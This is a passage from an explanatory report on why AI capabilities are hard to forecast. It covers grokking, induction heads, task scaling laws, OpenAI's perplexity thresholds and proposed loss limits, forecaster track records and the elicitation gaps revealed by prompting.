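With three relevant bits and a starting weight of 1, the solution is $w = 1/(1-t)$. The weight reaches 2 at $t = 0.5$, 10 at $t = 0.9$ and 100 at $t = 0.99$. Suppose the network has to pick each relevant bit out of a group of 10,000. The other bits add random noise of about 100 to the sum. At $t = 0.9$ the relevant weights have grown tenfold, but the noise is still much larger, so the network is wrong almost exactly half the time. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes in the last few per cent of training.

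To make the progress visible in ordinary networks, the researchers tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew gradually while accuracy stayed flat, and it looked different when the networks trained on random answers. Anyone can calculate it without knowing which bits matter. But it shows only that a network is learning something, not what it is learning, which the researchers knew because they had set the task.

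### Induction heads

A sudden change of this kind also happens in language models that train on ordinary text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models at Anthropic, using copies of each saved during training. It focused on attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" once, a model with induction heads is much better at completing the name the second time.

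The researchers measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The difference was less than 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for the larger models was perhaps the first 1 or 2 per cent of training.

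Induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning jumped, so the researchers tested whether the heads caused the jump. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, so models with only one layer never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning never jumped. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. Removing the induction heads from small models made up only of attention heads eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

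For their largest models, they had only correlations from about 15 saved copies of each, and they acknowledge that another change might have caused both the heads and the improvement. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds evidence from somewhat larger models. When their induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance on an artificial sequence task, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that induction heads caused the models' success at this task, though the models are small by current standards.

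When induction heads form, they cause a small bump in the overall loss because so much text repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues note that learning a rarer skill, such as arithmetic, causes no visible change in the loss.

### How a smooth loss can hide separate skills

The theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, is that many skills, each learned whole and the commonest first, can add up to a smooth loss curve. Suppose that the need for skill $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. The first skill then removes 1 unit of loss, the second a quarter and the third a ninth. After $n$ skills, the loss still to be removed is

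$$R_n = \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

| Skills learned | Loss still to be removed | Share of the starting 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 0.049 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 1.5% |

Each doubling of the number of skills the model has learned roughly halves the remaining loss, so developers see a smooth power law. Learning the twentieth skill lowers the loss by only 0.0025, but the model goes from failing to succeeding on text that requires that skill.

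To check this, the researchers trained networks on 500 artificial parity problems at once, some of which came up far more often than others. The loss on each problem stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different problems, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia family of models, which have up to 6.4 billion weights, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions rely on many skills at once. They admit that gradual learning throughout might be a simpler explanation, and call their assumption that everything comes in discrete units probably their riskiest. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance differences between runs,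 like those Zhao and colleagues later found.

The theory also predicts how quickly skills become rarer. To test this, the researchers sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to require the same skill in the smallest Pythia model. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the predicted 1.08. The method had an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result only weakly supports the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training, and offers alternatives in which one skill is learned only after another.

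If the theory is even roughly right, a model learns a skill late when that skill seldom helps it predict text, though the skill may still matter to people. For example, working attacks on bank software make up very little of the internet, so a model might learn to write them late.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

Even when each skill improves gradually, a task that combines several can become possible quite suddenly. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training pictures covered only some of the combinations. The generators learned to draw those first, then combinations that differed from a training picture in one property. They could draw a small blue triangle, which differed in two properties, only after around 40 passes through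 the data.

The image generators learned to change an object's colour late, and until they did, they failed at small blue triangles however well they handled shape and size. Averaging the scores for the three properties made progress look smooth, but Okawa and colleagues consider that average misleading, since a small red triangle is still the wrong picture when the request was for a blue one.

They offer a simple model of the process. If a network has a chance $p$ of learning each of $n$ skills at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

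$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^{t}\right)^{n}$$

If a network has a chance $p = 0.01$ of learning a given skill at each training step, it has a 63 per cent chance of having learned that skill after 100 steps and an 87 per cent chance after 200. The chance that it has learned all ten skills needed for a task rises from 1 per cent after 100 steps to 24 per cent after 200 and 60 per cent after 300.

This looks like the $p^L$ formula for tasks with many steps, but here the model fails because it lacks a skill altogether. Trying again won't help, so even testers who allow many attempts would see no sign that the model is only one skill short. A single new skill can also make many tasks possible at once. If a model with ten skills learns an eleventh, it gains 10 new pairs of skills and 45 new sets of three. Testers who checked the ten skills last month may have thought of few of those combinations.

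This explanation assumes that the skills are independent, and in the experiment with shapes, one slowly learned skill largely determined when the ability appeared. The researchers found partly similar results with photographs of faces, but they compare their networks to laboratory mice and warn against applying the findings directly to large models.

### Evidence from larger models

Large language models usually see each piece of text about once in pretraining, whereas the small networks that grokked went through the same few thousand examples thousands of times. A large language model as a whole is therefore less likely to memorise for a long time and then suddenly generalise.

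In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking on a smaller scale in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers published copies from throughout its pretraining. For each of ten copies, they measured the loss on samples of the training text, then fine-tuned the copy to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The loss on a particular group of texts would settle at a low level, and the model would get better at related questions some time later. The delay was longer for harder material, and there was no single moment at which everything improved.

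This is weaker evidence for sudden jumps than the word "grokking" suggests. The researchers grouped the test questions by when the model started answering them correctly and consistently, so each group's score was bound to rise sharply at about that point. They also counted a text as memorised if the loss on it was low and stable, but a model can have a low loss on a text it has never seen because it has learned how such texts usually go. The study does show that abilities keep improving after the loss on related text has stopped falling, which is another reason developers can't rely on the loss to track them.

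Reinforcement learning provides a much clearer jump. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-weight language model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to solve programming puzzles in a language they had invented for the purpose. At first it could not solve any of them, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed because there were none to reward, so the researchers first gave credit for each test case that a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions to less than 1 per cent. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

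This training method helps explain the jump. The model makes 16 attempts at each puzzle and learns nothing from a puzzle if all 16 fail. When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, only about 1.6 per cent of puzzles have at least one success, compared with about 81 per cent when one in ten succeeds. As the model improves, it can therefore learn from more of the puzzles, so progress starts very slowly and then speeds up.

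Sun and colleagues report the same pattern with other models and other kinds of problem, so it is probably not specific to one puzzle. But they had chosen the puzzles and were tracking the success rate, and a developer doing the same would notice the jump at once. The training would lead to a capability surprise only if it also produced an ability that nobody was measuring, as Goworek and colleagues suspect happened with GPT-6 Astra's skill at writing weights. Sun and colleagues' study gives some reason to think such side effects are limited. In related tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls, models could handle harder versions of what they had practised and combine skills they had learned separately, but they did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

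### Internal measurements as a warning

If a general method forms gradually before test scores rise, a developer who measured it could predict the jump. But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find out which five frequencies to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that researchers usually work out the completed mechanism first, then measure it in copies saved earlier in training. Developers would therefore get no such warning from the first model to gain an ability. They might get one from a later model if it learned much the same method and someone had already analysed the first.

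Induction heads are the most encouraging case. Because researchers know what these heads do, they can feed any language model a random sequence of tokens twice and see which heads respond to the repetition. Developers could monitor a dangerous ability in the same way if they understood its mechanism equally well. Researchers understand very few abilities that well, and the mechanism behind a complicated skill is likely to be much harder to work out than those behind copying or clock arithmetic.

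A measure of progress also can't be used to predict when the jump will come, and Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to do so. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) make a start in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In a simplified model, they find that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length, so an input twice as long takes about four times as long. Physics might eventually supply a more general method, since water freezes at a known temperature, but researchers do not yet agree on whether grokking is a phase transition like freezing. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists some who think it is and others who compare it to the slow settling of glass.

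Some measures, such as the largest change in any weight, require no knowledge of the ability in advance. Li and colleagues propose two others for models like OLMoE, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. One is how similar the routes of related texts are, and the other is how consistent the routes are from layer to layer. Both increased during training, and the researchers report that both correlate strongly with the model's later test scores. With only ten copies of one model, almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with rising scores, so this needs testing on other models. Even a reliable measure of this type would show only that the model was learning to generalise. A large model does that throughout training, so the measure would be a poor warning sign for any particular ability.

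Developers can do more about a danger they have already thought of. They can test separately for each skill it requires, as with the steps of a cyberattack, and watch closely when only one is missing. They would have to test often during training. In the puzzle experiment, a check at step 400 of the final stage would have found almost no complete solutions, but a few hundred steps later the model could solve nearly all of the puzzles. If a company keeps training a model after its release, the results of a safety test could go out of date just as quickly.

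## Forecasting abilities before a model is trained

A forecast made before training gives a developer more time to act than any later warning. The developer can prepare safeguards while the model trains, write tests for the abilities it expects, or decide against training the model. But developers have been much less successful at predicting which tasks a model will be able to do than at predicting its loss.

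### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI published an early success in 2023. As well as GPT-4's loss, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers a forecast of its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI made this forecast from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and over a set of problems $P$ the average logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

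$$-\mathbb{E}_P\left[\log \text{pass rate}(C)\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

$C$ is again the amount of computation, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants fitted to the small models. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the left-hand side is 2.0 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 14 per cent. Using a thousand times as much computation halves the left-hand side to 1.0, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 37 per cent.

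OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

The method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. It therefore predicts how much better a large model will be at something small models can already do occasionally. A completely new ability would have been most likely to appear in the 15 problems that OpenAI left out.

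OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities "remain hard to predict". One example was performance on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also scored in about the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI reported no advance forecast of that result.

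### From computation to loss to score

A more general method has two steps. The developer predicts the large model's loss from its computation, then converts the loss into a task score using a curve fitted to smaller models. The curve is often S-shaped:

$$\text{accuracy} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{\,k(L-L_0)}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $b$ is the score from guessing, and $a + b$ is the highest score the model can reach. $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

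In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used a series of small models to predict how accurately two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion weights, would answer multiple-choice tests. They based the predictions on the loss on each test's correct answers. Training the small models took about 1 per cent of the computation used for the larger ones. On four tests, the predictions for both larger models were within 2 percentage points. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) had already predicted the average error rate over a group of tasks, using experiments that took a twentieth of the target models' computation.

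These methods work poorly when all the small models are near the bottom of the curve. Suppose two small models have losses of 1.3 and 1.2 and score 29 and 34 per cent on a test where guessing earns 25. A curve that reaches 100 per cent fits both scores and predicts 91 per cent at a loss of 0.8. A curve that levels off at 60 per cent fits them equally well but predicts 59 per cent at that loss, so the developer can't tell from the small models which curve is right.

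The loss can also be a misleading guide to the score. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently on tasks. But models trained on the same mixture of data tend to have similar abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size or design, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Still, the relationship between loss and a given ability is not always predictable, and a lower loss sometimes comes with a worse score. A developer who changes the training data may also have to refit every curve.

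Another problem is that the loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model gets eight out of ten yes-or-no questions right and gives each chosen answer a probability of 80 per cent. Its loss is 0.50. A second model gets nine right but gives each chosen answer 99.9 per cent, and its one mistake raises its loss to 0.69. The first model therefore has the lower loss, although the second is more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses the general case and finds that a more confident model achieves a lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

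### Learning from other companies' models

Training even a series of small models is expensive, and the results may apply to only one company's methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used about 100 models that others had already trained and released.

They began with the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. These scores rise and fall together so closely that three numbers per model capture nearly all the variation. The most important of the three works as a measure of general ability. Within one family of models, it rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation:

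$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

$S$ is the ability measure, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are constants for the family $f$. Families differ in these constants because some developers get more from the same computation. The researchers assumed that the same S-shaped curve relates $S$ to success on a more complicated task in every family, so they could fit that curve to models from many companies at once.

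To test the method, the researchers fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones. The predictions worked well for several BIG-bench tasks on which abilities had seemed to emerge suddenly. With data from many more models close together in ability, the jumps looked like the steep parts of smooth curves. The researchers also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task.

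That last prediction required GPT-4's scores on the simpler tests, so it could only be made after GPT-4 was trained. To forecast a model's abilities before training, a developer must assume that the model will continue its family's trend, which a new training method can break. Published test scores can also mislead forecasters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training models on the kind of task in a test can make performance look more predictable than it is. Such training also makes models from different periods harder to compare, because newer models may have had more of it.

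### Bringing the threshold within reach

Both methods work only if some of the available models do better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked what a developer could predict when every existing model still did no better than chance.

Researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability to do it appear at a smaller size, and that more examples lower that size further. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured the size at which the ability appeared for each amount, and fitted a formula for how that size changed with the amount of data. Extending the formula back towards no fine-tuning gave an estimate of the size at which an ordinary model would gain the ability.

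The researchers tested the method on MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and a grammar test. Larger public models had already passed these thresholds, so the researchers could check their predictions. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

A fourfold range is useful for a company that makes each model modestly larger than the last, but it is far less than the thousandfold range of OpenAI's coding forecast. The method also requires examples of the task, so it cannot forecast an ability nobody has thought of. A company worried about attacks on power stations could collect or invent examples, but it would be deliberately training small models to do something dangerous.

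### How often the forecasts fail

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated why these predictions so often go wrong. They studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests and traced the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into its final score.

The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer usually rises predictably with computation. But its score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the correct answer from 10 to 20 per cent, and one wrong answer from 8 to 25 per cent. (The rest goes to text that is not among the options.) The model is now twice as likely to produce the right answer, but it gets the question wrong. The relationship with computation became weaker at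 each step of the calculation from probability to score.

One possible remedy is to forecast the wrong answers as well. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as computation grows, and thought scaling laws for the wrong answers might be possible. But for open-ended tasks, such as writing a program, nobody can list all the wrong answers.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results to measure how often forecasts succeed. Performance improved predictably on only 39 per cent of tasks. On the others, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or varied too much to show any trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could completely alter the pattern.

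The 39 per cent figure comes mostly from standard tests of small models, which researchers had chosen for other reasons, so it isn't the chance that a forecast for a new dangerous ability will be right. But it is a reason to ask, on hearing of one successful forecast, how many other tasks the researchers tried. OpenAI could make its coding forecast only for suitable problems, and some newer methods involve selecting groups of tasks that scale predictably. This selection makes forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't make results on the remaining tasks easier to predict.

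Work published in 2026 has done more to improve the methods than to remove these limits. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of public models. The network uses a model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens rather than their average. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for S-shaped curves. It also worked on tasks and model families that were not in its training data.

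That is an improvement for a company that wants to know how a training run will end, but the method only works on tasks that already have earlier scores. An average error of 2 per cent can also hide a few large errors, which are the ones that would surprise a developer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* finds that forecasting methods rest on assumptions that often fail in practice. Predicting a smoother quantity, such as the loss on the right answers, avoids some of the noise, but that quantity may not track the performance people care about.

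### Pachocki's thresholds

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the fullest account so far of how one company's models gained abilities as their loss fell. It gives the loss, or log-perplexity, of each base model on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the company had never released these figures before.

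The abilities in the table below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and from reports of the essay. The middle column converts each figure into the probability a model typically gives the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
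| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | New results on unsolved mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

The mathematical results are the best example of a surprise. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to questions that mathematicians had long thought about began appearing one after another in a single thread on the company's internal Slack. The typical probability had risen by only about two percentage points since the loss was 0.80.

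The company noticed this ability quickly because it was already testing for it. Pachocki is more worried about the next step, between 0.68 and 0.70. He expects further "transformative capabilities" there, but in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. If he is right, OpenAI can predict that a future model will have important new abilities and still fail to detect them. Pachocki is in a position to know, so his admission is unusually direct support for premise 1, that developers do not know every ability of their models.

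Pachocki's evidence is weaker support for a law connecting loss to ability, because he matched abilities to loss figures after seeing both and used only one company's models. His forecast that a much better model will have some new ability is unlikely to be wrong, because it doesn't name the ability. A stricter test would be to list several abilities before training, with the loss at which each should appear, and then check how many appeared at the predicted loss.

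He also thinks the intervals could get shorter. AI systems that help with research might find simple improvements to pretraining that people have overlooked, and he suggests that many such advances could come in quick succession as soon as 2027. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's loss had already started falling much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to its long-term research and spending on computers, and partly to automation. A faster fall would leave testers less time to study each new model before the next arrived, even if every ability appeared exactly where predicted.

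### A limit on the loss

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He wants an industry standard to set a first limit and specify what companies must achieve before passing it, which might include finding a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave no figure for the first limit and no date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the proposal.

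A limit on a model's loss is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to forecast particular abilities. A company can measure the loss throughout training and stop at an agreed value, regardless of what the model might have learned if training had continued. But a limit on specific abilities protects people only from the abilities it lists.

Pachocki admits that the loss has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies train on different data and measure the loss on different text, so their figures are hard to compare. The loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This may be the most serious weakness for a limit, because a company could keep its loss above an agreed level and still produce a much more capable system.

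The remaining weakness is that the loss floor is unknown. Mint quotes Pachocki as expecting smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, a limit near the floor would have to be very precise. Two models whose losses differ by 0.01, which might be only measurement error at one company, could have quite different abilities.

Microsoft showed that companies can already make some comparisons. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's own sample of code, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because the companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Someone could now check whether the two models have similar abilities after similar further training. If they don't, the thresholds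 in OpenAI's series may depend more on OpenAI's data and methods than on the loss itself.

For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the loss by the amount of raw text instead of the number of tokens:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

If a token averages four bytes, a loss of 0.819 is about 0.295 bits per byte. A model that predicts the same text equally well but uses five-byte tokens has a loss of 1.024 per token. It would look worse than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's scale, although it was as good as MAI-2 Base. Converting losses to bits per byte removes this distortion, but companies would still have to agree on the text and make sure that nobody had trained on it.

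### Reactions to the essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki says much the same about the precise thresholds, and neither he nor anyone else Mowshowitz quotes gives such a forecast, though some people may have made lucky guesses.

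Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on. Her view is compatible with Yudkowsky's, because a developer can set a limit on perplexity without knowing which dangerous ability would appear first. But the developer also needs some reason to think that models within the limit are safe, and perplexity alone doesn't provide one.

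Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. An artefact would matter most for claims about the pace of progress, such as the steep fall in 2026. It would not invalidate the mathematical results, which people can check separately.

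Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures and wants Anthropic, Google and others to do the same, starting with comparisons between models in the same family. He is less convinced that the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. Many things were improving at the same time, so the loss and the mathematical ability would have been correlated even if some other change was responsible. OpenAI could investigate this by giving an older base model the newer model's further training, then testing it on the same problems. If the older model started solving them too, better pretraining could not be the whole explanation.

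### The record of human forecasters

People can consider information that isn't in a curve, such as new techniques, where companies are spending money, and the chance that a trend will break. Their forecasts have still often been too low.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests. One test was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7 per cent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022 and 52 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

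At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3 per cent. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) gives all four results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right about the videos and too optimistic about the altered images, so they didn't underestimate progress on every test. They did worst on the test where developers changed their methods most. Google had trained Minerva further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common of many answers. The forecasters could not have predicted the combined effect of these changes by extrapolating from earlier models' scores.

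The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

The 2.3 per cent forecast could have been reasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But the bias seems to have continued. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it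 arrives before 2100. These dates could be reasonable even if the same people underestimate next year's test scores, because the definition requires a system to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A developer's employees know things that outside forecasters don't, such as the size of the next model and the results of unpublished experiments, so they may make better forecasts. But few companies publish their forecasts in advance. OpenAI said in 2023 that it hoped to register predictions for a range of abilities before large training runs, and hoped the practice would become common. Such a record would show whether developers underestimate their own models as much as outsiders do.

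### Why the total is easier to predict

Despite these missed forecasts, AI capabilities have risen surprisingly steadily on one measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines results from dozens of tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score gives about 165 at Astra's release, close to the actual 167.

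To calculate the index, Epoch gives each model an ability $C_m$ and each test a difficulty $D_t$ and a steepness $a_t$, and finds the values that best fit all the scores:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_t(C_m-D_t)}}$$

The index can rise steadily even when scores on single tests change abruptly. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.3, a model with an index of 133 scores 11 per cent and a model with an index of 147 scores 89 per cent. If the index rises 14 points a year, that change takes twelve months. The index as a whole rises smoothly because scores on easier tests have already levelled off by then and scores on harder ones have barely started to improve.

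A developer could use this formula to predict a jump in scores, but only with a good estimate of the test's difficulty. If the difficulty were 150 instead of 140, the model at 147 would score 29 per cent instead of 89. When every existing model scores close to zero, a developer can tell that the test is hard but can't estimate its difficulty from the results.

Averaging also cancels errors. Suppose that forecasts for single tests are typically wrong by $\sigma$ points, and that the errors on any two tests have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error in the average of $n$ tests is

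$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 40 tests, $\sigma = 15$ and unrelated errors, the average is off by about 2.4 points, because errors from abilities that arrive early nearly cancel errors from those that arrive late. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average is off by about 7 points, and adding more tests barely reduces this. A new technique that improves many abilities at once produces such correlated errors.

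Reasoning models may have changed the trend. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. At the earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year, the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 154 instead of 167. The total score is more regular than the scores that make it up, but its growth rate can still change, and a forecaster may need a year or more of new results to be sure that it has.

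Even a perfect forecast of the index would leave out anything the tests don't measure. A forecaster could have predicted Astra's score to within about two points by extending the trend from GPT-5, but could not have inferred from that score that Astra could write the weights of a network that plays *Breakout*.

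## Abilities that tests fail to show

Testers can find abilities that no forecaster predicted, such as Astra's skill at writing weights, but only if they ask the model in a way that brings those abilities out. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the test tried only one way of asking.

Let $s(m)$ be a model's score with method $m$, a particular combination of prompt, tools, extra training and computation. If testers try the methods in a set $T$, and $F$ contains every feasible method, then

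$$\max_{m\in T}s(m)\;\le\;\max_{m\in F}s(m)$$

A model's best test result is a lower bound on its ability, because the model may be able to do more than the test showed. Researchers call the work of getting a model to show an ability elicitation, and they call the difference between its best test result and its actual ability the elicitation gap. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that a developer's own evaluation is also only a lower bound. Such an evaluation therefore can't support a company's claim that its system is safe because it could not do serious harm, since that claim needs an upper bound.

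Testers can miss an ability simply because they make too few attempts. Suppose they give a model a task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is about 5 per cent when $p$ is 3 per cent. The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a 3 per cent success rate. At that rate, a user who makes another 100 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

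### One added sentence

The best-known example of a large elicitation gap comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which tested a version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7 per cent right. With "Let's think step by step" added before the answer, it wrote out its reasoning and got 78.7 per cent right. The same phrase raised the score of Google's PaLM from 25.5 to 66.1 per cent.

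The exact words mattered a great deal:

| Words added before the answer | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1% |

The prompt "Let's think" improved the model's score, but a tester who stopped there would still have underestimated the model by at least 21 points. Another prompt raised the score to 78.7 per cent. Even that was too low, because the same model reached 93.0 per cent when the prompt included eight worked examples.

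Some of the gains in the paper had less to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model first scored 12.7 per cent, far worse than guessing. When the researchers changed only the words that asked for the final answer, it scored 54.3 per cent, and step-by-step reasoning added almost nothing more. The first score mostly measured whether the model answered in the expected form. On MultiArith the same change raised the score only to 22.7 per cent, so most of the gain there came from reasoning.

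The original GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, also improved sharply with the added sentence. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested similar wording in 2021 without measuring its effect systematically. So for about two years GPT-3 had an ability that its users could have brought out with five words. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so this sentence should make much less difference today.

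### Gains as equivalent training computation

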